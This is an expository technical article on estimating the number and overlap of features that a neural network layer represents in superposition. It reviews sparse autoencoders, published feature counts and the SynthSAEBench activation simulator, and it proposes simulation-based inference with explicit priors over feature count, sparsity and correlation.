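# Estimating how many features a neural network represents, and how much they overlap, by simulation-based inference

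## Features, superposition and inference by simulation

A neural network passes its input, such as a sentence, through a series of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers. Many researchers think that such a list carries information about far more properties of the input than it has entries, but nobody knows how many more. One proposed way to estimate the number is to write a program that makes artificial lists from a known number of properties, run it under many settings, and keep the settings whose output resembles lists from a real network. Statisticians call this kind of estimation simulation-based inference (SBI). Physicists, astronomers and neuroscientists already use it for models that are easy to run but hard to solve.

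### Features as directions

For each input, a layer produces a list of numbers called its activation vector. The length of the list is the layer's width, $D$. One can picture the vector as an arrow in $D$-dimensional space. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a text being in French or mentioning a dog.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, argued that networks generally represent a feature as a direction. When a feature is present with strength $c$, the activation vector contains $c$ times a fixed vector $d$, and when several features are present their vectors add. Part of the evidence is word-vector arithmetic, in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a vector near "queen". They were less sure how to define a feature. They considered three definitions and used the third, that a feature is a property to which a large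 enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron, but conceded that it is slightly circular.

A space of $D$ dimensions has room for only $D$ directions at right angles to one another, but the number that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with $D$, for any fixed small tolerance. So a network can represent $N$ features with $N$ much larger than $D$, provided that some of their directions overlap. This is called superposition, and it causes interference. When one feature is active, or "fires", it also produces a little activity along every direction that overlaps with its own. Interference does little harm if features are sparse, meaning that each fires on few inputs, because overlapping features then seldom fire together.

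Elhage and colleagues observed superposition in a small network with five features and two dimensions. When the features were dense, the network stored only the two most important ones, each in its own dimension. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite arrows. At 90%, it stored all five, as arrows pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

### Two features in one dimension

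*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through an example small enough to solve by hand. A layer represents two features with a single number, $h$. The first feature adds $+1$ to $h$ when it fires, the second adds $-1$, and each fires independently with probability $p$. A simple rule for recovering the features is that a positive $h$ means the first fired, a negative $h$ means the second fired, and zero means neither did. This rule fails only when both fire, because they cancel and $h$ is zero. That happens with probability $p^2$, or on one input in 10,000 if $p$ is 0.01.

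The share of each feature's variance that the rule recovers is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{p}{1-p},$$

which comes to 0.99 at $p = 0.01$, 0.89 at $p = 0.1$ and nothing at all at $p = 0.5$. Sparsity is doing the work here, together with the rule's nonlinearity: the best linear formula recovers exactly half of the variance, however rare the features are. Sharing the dimension also beats the obvious alternative of storing one feature perfectly and always guessing that the other is absent. The alternative has a total squared error of $p$, against $2p^2$ for the shared code, so at $p = 0.01$ sharing is fifty times better.

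Someone who sees only $h$, and doesn't know how it was produced, observes $+1$ and $-1$ equally often and zero the rest of the time. A single feature that can take either sign would produce the same distribution. To conclude that there are two features, the observer has to assume something about how features behave, for example that their strengths are never negative.

### The additive model

The usual assumptions for larger cases form an additive model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, a benchmark built on artificial activations, write it as

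$$a = \sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i\, d_i + b.$$

Here $a$ is the activation vector, $d_i$ is a unit vector giving the direction of feature $i$, $c_i$ is the strength of that feature on the current input, and $b$ is a constant offset. Most of the $c_i$ are zero on any given input, and each feature $i$ has its own firing probability $p_i$. The two-feature case is this model with $D = 1$, $d_1 = +1$, $d_2 = -1$ and $b = 0$. A full simulator also has settings for how strongly features overlap, which ones tend to fire together, and which can fire only when a more general one does, as "golden retriever" requires "dog". $\theta$ stands for all of these settings, including $N$.

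The most common tool for inferring features from activations is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network with two halves. The encoder turns an activation vector into a long list of numbers, called latents, most of which are zero. The decoder multiplies each non-zero latent by its own direction and adds up the results to rebuild the original vector. The SAE is trained to rebuild the vector accurately from few non-zero latents. If training succeeds, each latent's direction is close to some $d_i$.

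An SAE is an unreliable way to count features, because the count it gives is largely set by the number of latents chosen before training. The directions it learns are also unreliable. None of the SAE designs that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested recovered the planted features perfectly, even on data made to fit the additive model exactly.

### Why nobody computes the likelihood

The textbook way to estimate $\theta$ would be to compute its likelihood, the probability of the recorded activations under each setting, and to prefer settings that make it high. For activations $a_1, \dots, a_n$ from $n$ inputs, the additive model gives

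$$p(a_1,\dots,a_n \mid \theta) = \int p(U \mid \theta)\, \prod_{t=1}^{n} \Big[\sum_{z \in \{0,1\}^N} P(z \mid \theta)\; p(a_t \mid z, U, \theta)\Big]\, dU,$$

where $U$ stands for all $N$ directions together and $z$ is a firing pattern, a string of $N$ zeros and ones that records which features are on.

The first obstacle is the size of the sum over firing patterns. Each of the $N$ features either fires or doesn't, so there are up to $2^N$ patterns per input. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's standard configuration has 16,384 features, and $2^{16384}$ has 4,933 digits. Even if the sum is restricted to patterns with exactly 34 active features, the average in that configuration, it has more than $10^{104}$ terms.

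The directions are unknown, so the integral runs over every arrangement of them. With 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions, that means about 12.6 million coordinates. All the inputs share the same directions, so the integral doesn't split into small separate problems. If the directions were known, sparse recovery methods could often find the few plausible patterns for each input and ignore the rest.

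Running the model forwards is easy by comparison. It involves picking a direction for each feature, choosing at random which features fire, and adding up the vectors of those that do. *Simulation-Based Inference* (Deistler, Boelts and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the same contrast with a thrown ball. The angle of the throw is the parameter, the distance is the observation, and a random tailwind is the hidden variable. With one hidden variable, one can still integrate it out to obtain the likelihood. Many real simulators have thousands, and for those the practical approach is to run the simulator and examine its output.

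### Keeping the settings that match

SBI is usually Bayesian. The prior, $p(\theta)$, is a distribution over settings that describes how plausible each one is before seeing the data. The posterior, $p(\theta \mid \text{data})$, is the distribution after seeing the data, and it can be wide or have several peaks. In the ball example, a distance of 13 metres fits a low throw and a high one but nothing in between, so the posterior over angles has two peaks, which a single best estimate would not show.

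Real and simulated activations never agree number for number, so the comparison goes through summary statistics, numbers computed in the same way from both sets. The simplest algorithm is rejection approximate Bayesian computation (ABC):

1. Draw a setting $\theta$ from the prior.
2. Run the simulator at that setting to get a set of artificial activations.
3. Compute the summary statistics of the artificial activations and compare them with those of the real ones.
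4. Keep $\theta$ if the difference is within a chosen tolerance, and discard it otherwise.

After many rounds, the kept settings are an approximate sample from the posterior.

A toy run can stay in one dimension. Let $N$ features share the number $h$, half of them adding $+1$ and half $-1$, each firing with probability $p$. The unknowns are $N$ and $p$, and the two statistics are the variance of $h$ and the share of inputs on which $h$ is zero. Suppose that the "real" layer has $N = 4$ and $p = 0.1$. Its variance is then 0.360 and its share of zeros 0.689. With a tolerance of 0.04 on each statistic, six draws might go as follows (the values are exact expectations, and an actual simulation would scatter around them):

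| $N$ | $p$ | Variance of $h$ | Share of zeros | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.095 | 0.905 | discard |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.625 | discard |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.360 | 0.689 | keep |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.840 | 0.425 | discard |
| 8 | 0.05 | 0.380 | 0.693 | keep |
| 20 | 0.02 | 0.392 | 0.696 | keep |

The three kept draws have values of $N$ between 4 and 20, but $N$ times $p$, the average number of features active on one input (L0), is 0.4 in all of them. These two statistics therefore constrain L0 quite well but leave $N$ very uncertain. A tolerance of 0.01 would keep only the correct draw, but estimating the variance that precisely takes a lot of data. With 1,000 recorded inputs, the variance has a standard error of about 0.02, which is as large as the difference in variance between four features and eight.

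Deistler and colleagues explain that a small tolerance generally gives an accurate posterior but accepts very few draws. They add that a sensible distance measure is harder to design for higher-dimensional data. Newer algorithms train a neural network to output the posterior, so they don't need a tolerance.

### Has anyone done it?

Researchers have already built simulators of activations to test SAEs against features they planted themselves, but they had to choose the settings by judgement. Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, an early example from an AI safety company, used 512 features in 256 dimensions (2 per dimension), with 5 active on average. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses 3,200 features in 100 dimensions (32 per dimension), with 20 active. SynthSAEBench uses 16,384 features in 768 dimensions (about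 21 per dimension), with 34 active.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso write that, because the true features of language models are unknown, "we do not know how to set hyperparameters" such as the number of features, the correlations, the degree of hierarchy and the level of superposition. Elhage and colleagues had already listed the sparsity of real models' features among their open questions, and *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024) had called the number of features that models use "poorly understood".

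SBI would replace the guess with an estimate, but apparently nobody has yet carried out the whole procedure. Ten differently worded literature searches in December 2026 found no study that fits such a simulator to a real network's activations, though they could have missed work that uses other terms. The nearest match by title, *Simulation Based Inference of a Simple Neural Network Structure* (2026), concerns biological neurons. It uses the spikes of ten cells to estimate a parameter of the random graph that connects the neurons, and it relies on a summary statistic because maximum likelihood is infeasible. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) measures superposition in real networks, but it uses the entropy of SAE activations and doesn't fit a simulator.

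Two older studies came closer to SBI. In one, Conjecture trained SAEs of many sizes on its artificial data and recorded three diagnostics: how many latents never fired, how the training loss changed with the sparsity penalty, and how closely the directions learned by SAEs of different sizes matched. It then computed the same diagnostics for a language model with 31 million parameters. In effect, it compared summary statistics by eye at a single simulator setting, and the two sets didn't match. Conjecture planned next to find out which changes to the artificial data would make the plots match, which is more or less the SBI question. It also reported weak evidence for over 100,000 features in a model of width 256. The lead author later regretted giving a figure and strongly suspected that the language-model results came from too little training.

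Deng, Tao and Benton (2023), in *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, went further with a single parameter, L0, the number of active features. They generated artificial activations with a known L0, broke them down into sparse sums of learned directions, and looked for a statistic that would recover the known value. A rescaled version of the training loss tracked L0 up to about 20, then flattened out. They applied this statistic to token embeddings, the vectors that represent individual words and word pieces, from several small language models. The values fell within the reliable range and well below those for random Gaussian data.

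The result is a calibrated point estimate of L0, with no posterior. It gives no information about $N$, and the statistic was appealing partly because it barely changed with the number of planted features. Deng and colleagues also warn that the statistic may work less well when features far outnumber dimensions, because the sum of many small contributions becomes close to Gaussian. Language models may well be in that regime.

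## What is being counted, and the estimates made so far

Published counts of a network's features range from about 5,000 to tens of millions, partly because the networks differ in size and partly because researchers counted different things. "Number of features" can mean the directions a layer uses, the features a decoder can read back from that layer, the features a network can compute, or the latents in an SAE.

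### Directions and readable features

In the additive model, $N$ is the number of features that have their own direction and some chance of firing, however small, whether or not later layers use them. It excludes concepts that the network expresses by combining features. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of New York City, which a network could pick out with one feature for "large non-capital city" and another for "in New York state". A network can therefore express many more concepts than it has features.

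A feature can also have a direction and still be unreadable. Shi and colleagues describe three features in two dimensions, with directions 120 degrees apart and strengths that are never negative. If only one feature fires, a simple decoder recovers it exactly by projecting the activation vector onto each direction and replacing negative results with zero. If all three fire equally, they cancel and the activation vector is zero, just as it is when nothing fires, so no decoder can tell the two cases apart. Whether this layer has three readable features depends on how often all three fire together.

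To count readable features, Shi and colleagues define the packing degree. One first chooses a class of decoders and a tolerance $\varepsilon$, then looks for the largest set $F$ of features that meets two conditions. Each feature in $F$ must overlap with at least one other feature in $F$, and a single decoder from the class must recover every one of them with an $R^2$ of at least $1-\varepsilon$. The packing degree is the size of that set per dimension:

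$$\kappa_\varepsilon = \frac{\max |F|}{D}.$$

For the two features that share one dimension, the packing degree is 2 if any decoder is allowed and the features are rare enough. If only linear decoders are allowed and $\varepsilon$ is below one half, the packing degree is 0, because the best linear decoder recovers only half of each feature's variance. Oddly, a layer with $D$ features at right angles also has a packing degree of 0 rather than 1, because none of them overlap.

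The choice of decoder matters in wide layers too. Suppose up to $k$ features can be active at once, in any combination. A single linear decoder that handles every combination needs a width that grows almost as fast as $k^2$. A decoder that searches for the sparsest explanation of each activation vector needs a width only roughly proportional to $k$, if the directions are suitable. In both cases the required width grows only logarithmically with the number of candidate features, so a layer can have a very large $N$ but far fewer features that a given decoder can read.

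### Computable features

A layer that represents "mentions a hotel" and "mentions Paris" doesn't have a feature for "mentions both". A later layer has to compute that feature, which takes much more of the network's capacity than storing it. Adler and Shavit proved a limit on how many such combinations a network can compute, and Shi and colleagues restate it.

The idea behind the proof is to count bits. Suppose that an architecture must be able to output any list of $M$ given combinations, in any order, depending on how one sets its weights. There are $M!$ orders, so the weights must hold about $M \log M$ bits. A network with a fixed number of $D \times D$ layers and a fixed number of bits per weight has only about $D^2$ bits. It follows that

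$$M = O\!\left(\frac{D^2}{\log D}\right).$$

For $D = 768$, $D^2/\ln D$ is about 89,000, but this is not an actual upper limit because the theorem gives the bound only up to an unspecified constant factor. Still, as $D$ increases, the bound grows far more slowly than the number of nearly perpendicular directions.

The bound applies to an architecture that can be configured to produce any member of a large family of outputs, so it doesn't limit a network that computes one particular set of outputs. Shi and colleagues describe a construction that, for a fixed number of active features, makes every pairwise combination of $N$ features readable at a width that grows only as a power of $\log N$. We therefore can't infer how many features a trained network computes from its width alone.

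### How crowded a layer is

The simplest measure of superposition is the ratio $N/D$, which is about 21 in SynthSAEBench. It takes no account of how the directions are arranged. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore use the mean max absolute cosine similarity,

$$\rho_{\rm mm} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{j\neq i} |d_i \cdot d_j|.$$

The measure of overlap is the largest absolute cosine between a feature's direction and any other feature's direction, averaged over all features. It is 0 if all the directions are at right angles, 0.5 for the three arrows in a plane, 0.81 for the pentagon from *Toy Models of Superposition*, and 1 for the two opposite features in one dimension.

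For random directions, the value follows from a known distribution. The squared cosine between two of them has a $\text{Beta}(1/2, (D-1)/2)$ distribution, whose mean is $1/D$. In 768 dimensions, a typical cosine is therefore about 0.036. But $\rho_{\rm mm}$ uses the largest of $N-1$ cosines. If $F_D$ is the cumulative distribution function of that Beta distribution, then

$$P\big(\max_{j \neq i} |d_i \cdot d_j| \le x\big) = \big[F_D(x^2)\big]^{N-1},$$

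$$E[\rho_{\rm mm}] = \int_0^1 \Big(1 - \big[F_D(x^2)\big]^{N-1}\Big)\, dx.$$

With 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, this comes to about 0.15, the value that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report for their benchmark.

They also give an approximation, $\sqrt{\ln N / D}$, which yields only 0.11. It seems to be missing a factor of two inside the square root. The cosines are roughly normal with variance $1/D$, so the chance that one exceeds $x$ falls approximately as $e^{-Dx^2/2}$. Setting this equal to $1/N$ gives $\sqrt{2 \ln N / D}$, or 0.16. A computer can evaluate the exact formula in a fraction of a second, so there is little reason to use either approximation.

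Two layers can have similar feature overlap but very different ratios of features to dimensions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose their configuration partly because they estimate that a billion features in about 2,000 dimensions would overlap to a similar degree. The exact formula gives an overlap of about 0.14 for that case. But that layer would have 500,000 features per dimension, compared with 21 in their configuration, so $\rho_{\rm mm}$ alone is a poor guide to $N$.

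Overlap also depends on the arrangement. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso write that the best possible arrangement has essentially the same $\rho_{\rm mm}$ as a random one, but this is too strong. Take the 1,024 coordinate axes of a 1,024-dimensional space, and add the rows of a Hadamard matrix, a square array of $+1$s and $-1$s whose rows are all at right angles to one another. After scaling the rows to unit length, one has 2,048 directions, and no two of them have an absolute cosine above 1/32, or 0.031. For 2,048 random directions, $\rho_{\rm mm}$ would be about 0.11. There is a general lower limit, the Welch bound, on the largest overlap in any set of $N$ directions:

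$$\max_{i\neq j} |d_i \cdot d_j| \ge \sqrt{\frac{N-D}{D(N-1)}}.$$

For the benchmark's $N$ and $D$, it is 0.035, less than a quarter of the random value. This doesn't show whether any arrangement of that size gets close to it.

Trained networks may not arrange their features at random. Shi and colleagues review toy models in which features that fire together form clusters, which would raise $\rho_{\rm mm}$. Other toy models spread their most frequent features more evenly than random placement would. It is therefore safer to treat overlap as a separate unknown than to calculate it from $N$ and $D$.

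### Effective features

All of the measures so far require known directions. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* describes one that doesn't. The procedure is to train an SAE on a layer, run it on many inputs, and add up how strongly each latent fires. If $z_{it}$ is the activation of latent $i$ on input $t$, the latent's share of the total is

$$q_i = \frac{\sum_t |z_{it}|}{\sum_j \sum_t |z_{jt}|}.$$

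The effective feature count is the exponential of the entropy of these shares,

$$N_{\rm eff} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i q_i \ln q_i\Big),$$

and dividing it by the number of neurons gives the level of superposition. If 100 latents have equal shares, $N_{\rm eff}$ is 100. If four latents have shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%, it is only 2.6.

$N_{\rm eff}$ is similar to the diversity indices that ecologists use, in which a species with very few members barely raises the index. The paper interprets it as the smallest number of neurons that could encode the features without interference, which can't be right in general. For two features with shares of 99% and 1%, $N_{\rm eff}$ is 1.06, but encoding them without interference takes two dimensions.

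$N_{\rm eff}$ can be much smaller than $N$. Suppose a layer has a million features, an SAE recovers all of them perfectly, and their shares are inversely proportional to rank, so the tenth feature has a tenth of the first one's share. $N_{\rm eff}$ is then about 10,900. With ten million features it would be about 39,800, so a tenfold increase in $N$ less than quadruples $N_{\rm eff}$.

*Superposition as Lossy Compression* reports a test on 100 toy networks that each compressed 20 features into five neurons. The measure, calculated from SAE latents, had a correlation of 0.94 with reference values from the networks' weights. This is good evidence that the measure ranks networks correctly, but weaker evidence about absolute numbers, since the correlation would be just as high if every count were twice what it should be.

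Another test applied SAEs of many sizes to a network with 64 hidden neurons trained on small parity puzzles. With a sparsity penalty of 0.1 or more, the count levelled off as the SAE grew. With a penalty of 0.01 it kept rising, apparently because the SAE was splitting features into finer pieces, and with a penalty of 10 most features disappeared. The count therefore depends partly on the choice of penalty.

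In trained networks, the measure gave some interesting comparisons:

- Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, reduced the effective count by up to half.
- Networks that reversed or sorted short sequences had about 12 and 10 effective features. When the researchers squeezed them into fewer dimensions than that, they began to fail and showed no superposition.
- Training image classifiers to resist adversarial attacks up to doubled the count on two-class tasks, but cut it by up to 60% on ten-class tasks.

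The main language-model example is Pythia-70M, which has 70 million parameters. In one of its early layers, about 21,000 latents fired at least sometimes. The paper's text gives an effective count of 5,600, but a caption gives 10,000, or 20 times the number of neurons, for what appears to be the same layer. The paper recommends using the measure to compare networks under identical conditions, not as a literal count.

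### Tokens as features

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, chose the features in advance instead of finding them with SAEs. They studied the language-model head, the matrix that turns a model's final activation vector into a score for each possible next token, and treated each of its rows, one per token, as a feature direction. There are more than 50,000 tokens and at most a few thousand dimensions, so the rows must overlap.

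They wanted to explain why larger models have lower loss. In a toy network, they found two regimes. Under weak superposition, the network represents only the most frequent features, and how loss falls with width depends on how common the ignored features are. Under strong superposition, the network represents all the features, and the loss comes from interference between them. Squared overlaps average roughly $1/D$, so the loss also falls roughly as $1/D$ for a wide range of feature frequencies.

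They then examined four families of open models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia), with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. No token's row had shrunk to zero, and the mean squared overlap between rows fell roughly as $1/D$, although the data were noisy. After subtracting a constant for each combination of model family and dataset, they found that loss fell as $D^{-0.91 \pm 0.04}$, whereas the toy network predicts $D^{-1}$. They concluded that language models are in strong superposition.

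The fit is suggestive, but wider models are usually deeper as well, and depth also reduces loss, so the 0.91 doesn't measure the effect of interference alone. Liu and colleagues suppose that the part of the loss due to limited depth falls at a similar rate, but they don't know its form.

The study is even weaker evidence about the number of features. Its count is assumed to equal the vocabulary size, but a model presumably represents many things besides which token comes next. The overlaps could not have revealed a different number either, because the mean squared cosine between random directions is $1/D$ whether there are 50,000 of them or 50 million.

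### Counting latents

The largest well-known figure comes from Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic, who in 2024 trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. Dead latents, which never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens, made up 2%, 35% and 65% of the three SAEs, leaving about 12 million live ones in the largest. Fewer than 300 latents were active on a typical token, and together they explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

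The 34 million figure reflects a decision about how much computing power to spend, and the 12 million figure depends on how well the training went, so neither is an estimate of $N$. There are also reasons to think that the count is too high in some respects and too low in others.

One latent can represent several features, and several latents can represent the same feature. The smallest SAE had one latent for San Francisco, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven for more specific aspects of the city. If the model has only one San Francisco feature, counting the largest SAE's latents would overstate the number by ten.

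However, the largest SAE clearly missed some concepts. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of them. For chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, they found that whether a concept had a latent depended on how often its word appeared in text. An SAE had an even chance of having a latent for a concept when the concept's frequency was slightly below one over the number of live latents. With 12 million live latents, that is slightly less than once in 12 million tokens. By the same rule, an SAE would need about a billion live latents to have the same chance of representing a concept that appears once in a billion tokens.

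Templeton and colleagues thought it quite likely that they were "orders of magnitude short" of finding all the features, and said that they had no estimate of the total. The frequency rule helps explain the lack of an estimate, because it predicts that larger SAEs will keep finding rarer concepts, but not at what size they will stop finding new ones. When an SAE has no latent for a concept, such as a rare borough, the model may have no separate feature for it either, and might instead represent it by combining more general features.

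### Why the numbers can't be compared

| Work | Where | What it counts | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Superposition as Lossy Compression* | An early layer of Pythia-70M | Latents, weighted by activity | 5,600 or 10,000 |
| Liu and colleagues | Output matrices of four model families | Tokens in the vocabulary | Over 50,000 |
| Templeton and colleagues | Middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet | Latents that fire | About 12 million of 34 million |
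| Adler and Shavit, as restated by Shi and colleagues | Any network of width $D$ and fixed depth | Outputs that it can be set to compute | At most of order $D^2/\log D$ |

Dividing by width would not put these figures on a common scale. Anthropic didn't publish the size of Claude 3 Sonnet, so nobody outside the company can calculate its number of latents per dimension. More importantly, the figures would differ even for the same layer. With 768 dimensions and random directions, the imaginary layer with a million features would have 1,302 features per dimension, a $\rho_{\rm mm}$ of about 0.18 and an effective count of about 10,900. An SAE with 4,096 latents would yield a count of at most 4,096. All of these correctly describe the layer, but only the number of features per dimension gives $N$ directly.

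The 2026 survey by Shi and colleagues lists seven quantities that researchers have called capacity or used to discuss it. They include the number of directions per dimension, the widths that different decoders need, and the number of distinguishable messages a layer can carry, which is unbounded unless one assumes limited precision. Shi and colleagues argue that seemingly conflicting results often come from different assumptions about decoders, feature distributions or permitted errors. Their packing degree makes those choices explicit, changing the question from "how many features does this layer have?" to "how many features per dimension can this kind of decoder read, to this accuracy, on these inputs?"

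This question is better defined, and it can be answered for a toy model because the experimenter supplies the features. For a trained network, we can't get a count this way. Shi and colleagues point out that one would first have to propose what the features are and estimate their directions, which is the original problem. They also note that a later layer may use a feature even if nobody can reconstruct its value accurately, so a count of readable features could miss some that matter.

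Fitting a simulator to a real layer could in principle answer both versions of the question. $N$ would be one of the simulator's parameters. Because the simulator's features are known, one could also run any decoder on its artificial activations and calculate the packing degree directly, although the accuracy of the result would depend on how well the simulator fits the layer.

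## A simulator of activations with adjustable features

The best-developed candidate for the simulator is the program that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso wrote to generate the data for SynthSAEBench.

### From settings to an activation vector

The program first gives each feature a direction. It draws a vector $g_i$ of $D$ independent normal numbers and scales it to length one:

$$d_i = \frac{g_i}{\lVert g_i\rVert}.$$

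An optional step then pushes the directions apart by gradient descent on

$$\sum_{i\neq j}(d_i\cdot d_j)^2+\lambda\sum_i(\lVert d_i\rVert-1)^2.$$

This step has little effect when features far outnumber dimensions. For random directions, the first sum is $N(N-1)/D$ on average, and no arrangement can bring it below $N(N-D)/D$. With 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, the step can reduce the sum by at most 4.7% from that average.

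The directions stay fixed from then on, while the program decides afresh for each input which features fire. Each feature has a firing probability that follows a power law, $p_i \propto i^{-\alpha}$, scaled to lie between a minimum and a maximum. To make some features fire together, the program draws one normal number $x_i$ per feature and lets the feature fire if that number exceeds a threshold:

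$$z_i = 1 \text{ if } x_i > \Phi^{-1}(1-p_i), \text{ otherwise } 0,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A feature with a firing probability of 10% has a threshold of 1.28. If the normal numbers are correlated, so are the firings. Each number has a shared part and a private part:

$$x_i = \sum_{k=1}^{r} F_{ik}\,\epsilon_k + \sqrt{\delta_i}\,\eta_i,\qquad \delta_i = 1-\sum_{k=1}^{r} F_{ik}^2.$$

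All features share the $r$ random numbers $\epsilon_k$, while $\eta_i$ is specific to feature $i$. The loadings $F_{ik}$ are random, with standard deviation $s$, called the correlation scale. With a rank $r$ of 25, the program stores about 410,000 loadings for 16,384 features, instead of the 268 million entries of a full correlation matrix. The loadings are independent of the directions, so features that fire together overlap no more than other pairs.

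A feature that fires gets a strength from a normal distribution, with negative values replaced by zero:

$$c_i = z_i\,\max(0,\ \mu_i+\sigma_i\,\varepsilon_i).$$

The program then applies the hierarchy, in which features form trees. It sets a child's strength to zero if the parent is off. If several mutually exclusive siblings are on, such as "dog" and "bird", it keeps one at random. Finally, it can scale the child by how strongly the parent fires relative to the parent's mean strength $\bar\mu_{\rm parent}$:

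$$c_{\rm child}\leftarrow c_{\rm child}\cdot\frac{c_{\rm parent}}{\bar\mu_{\rm parent}}.$$

These rules make children fire less often than the user specified. To compensate, the program multiplies a child's firing probability before applying them, by $1/p_{\rm parent}$ for the parent rule and by $1+\sum_{j} p_j/p_{\rm parent}$ for the sibling rule, where $j$ runs over the child's siblings. The activation vector is then the sum given by the additive model.

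### One sample by hand

One example has four features in two dimensions. Their directions are $(1, 0)$ for "animal", $(0.6, 0.8)$ for "dog", $(-0.6, 0.8)$ for "bird" and $(0.8, -0.6)$ for "French". Dog and bird are exclusive children of animal, and the offset is $(0.3, -0.4)$. The firing probabilities follow a power law with exponent 1. The single shared random number is drawn as 1.0, and the four loadings are 0.6, 0.6, 0 and $-0.6$. Animal's private number is 0.5, so its normal number is $0.6\times1.0+0.8\times0.5=1.0$.

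| | Animal | Dog | Bird | French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specified firing probability | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Probability after compensation | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Threshold | 0.25 | −0.43 | 0.00 | 1.28 |
| Normal number drawn | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Above threshold? | yes | yes | yes | no |
| On after the tree rules? | yes | yes | no | no |
| Strength drawn | 6.0 | 4.0 | – | – |
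| Final strength | 6.0 | 4.8 | 0 | 0 |

Dog and bird both pass their thresholds, and the random choice between them falls on dog. Animal's mean strength is 5, so a strength of 6 is 1.2 times the usual value, and the program multiplies dog's strength by 1.2 as well. The activation vector is

$$6.0\,(1,0)+4.8\,(0.6,0.8)+(0.3,-0.4)=(9.18,\ 3.44).$$

A real network's layer would show only those last two numbers.

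### The standard setting

Very little of the benchmark's standard configuration comes from a real network.

| Setting | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Width $D$ | 768 | Same as the language model Pythia-160m |
| Length of activation vectors | Mean 28, standard deviation 5 | Matched to layer 10 of Pythia-160m |
| Feature count $N$ | 16,384 | Chosen, partly for speed |
| Firing probabilities | Exponent 0.5, from 0.4 down to 0.0005 | Chosen; power laws are common for concepts in natural data |
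| L0 | 34 | Follows from the firing probabilities and the trees |
| Mean strengths | 5.0 (frequent) to 4.0 (rare) | Chosen |
| Correlation | Rank 25, scale 0.1 | Chosen |
| Hierarchy | 128 trees covering 10,880 features, all siblings exclusive | Chosen |
| Length of the offset $b$ | 0.5 | Chosen |

Different combinations of feature count and strength can match the length equally well. Thirty-four nearly perpendicular features with strengths of about 4.8 give a vector of length $\sqrt{34}\times4.8\approx28$, but so do 136 features with half that strength.

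The correlations are weak. At rank 25 and scale 0.1, the normal numbers of two typical features have a correlation of about 0.05, positive or negative. Two features that each fire on 0.2% of inputs, with a correlation of $+0.05$, would fire together about 1.6 times as often as independent ones, but still on only about six inputs in a million. Decode Research's *Training SAEs on Synthetic Data*, a guide to the same software, uses correlations between 0.3 and 0.8 in its 16-feature example and a power-law exponent of 1.0, which gives some idea of how arbitrary these choices are.

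L0 is less adjustable than it looks because the trees limit how often features can fire. If the program stretches the power law linearly between its two limits, the specified firing probabilities add up to about 59, not 34. But at most one of a parent's four children can fire at a time, and only when the parent does, so the children's probabilities can't add up to more than the parent's. In most families the specified values break this rule. For example, if the program gives the 128 roots the highest probabilities, the last root has a specified probability of 3.3% and its four children have about 1.3% each, or 5.3% in total. Capping the children's total at the parent's probability in every family brings the overall sum down to about 34. It also gives about 25 for the 4,096 most frequent features, which agrees with the figure in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's documentation. They find that the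 compensation substantially improves the match between specified and actual rates, but no compensation could make the match exact in families that break the rule.

### Making the settings unknown

SBI treats the settings as a list of unknowns, $\theta$, each with a prior. The width is known, and subtracting the mean from both real and simulated activations removes the need to estimate $b$. The proposed $\theta$ has the following eight entries.

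| Entry of $\theta$ | Prior | What the prior assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Feature count $N$ | Log-uniform, 1,000 to 1 million | Every tenfold range is equally plausible, up to a hard limit |
| L0 | Log-uniform, 5 to 500 | Inputs activate at most a few hundred features |
| Power-law exponent $\alpha$ | Uniform, 0 to 1 | One power law covers common and rare features |
| Correlation scale $s$ | Uniform, 0 to 0.12 | Correlations are random and of rank 25 |
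| Share of features in trees | Uniform, 0 to 1 | All trees have the benchmark's shape |
| Mean strength $\mu$ | Log-uniform, 1 to 20 | Common and rare features are equally strong when they fire |
| Relative spread $\sigma/\mu$ | Uniform, 0 to 1 | Strengths are roughly bell-shaped, with the same spread for all features |
| Clustering $\kappa$ | Uniform, 0 to 0.5 | Only features in the same tree overlap more than chance |

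The prior on $N$ matters most. Under the prior above, the chance that $N$ exceeds 100,000 is one third. If the upper limit were a billion, the chance would be two thirds. When the data constrain $N$ only weakly, as in the toy run with two statistics, the choice of limit largely determines the estimate. The limit of a million reflects how many features the program can comfortably simulate, and there is no good reason to think that real layers have no more features than that.

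L0 and the exponent can't have fully independent priors, because a steep power law with a high L0 would require the most common feature to fire with a probability above one (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026, *Emergent Phases of Superposition*). With 10,000 features and an L0 of 50, the exponent has to stay below 0.70. The simulator would have to reject impossible combinations or flatten the top of the power law. It would also have to rescale the firing probabilities until L0, after applying the tree rules, equals the value drawn from the prior.

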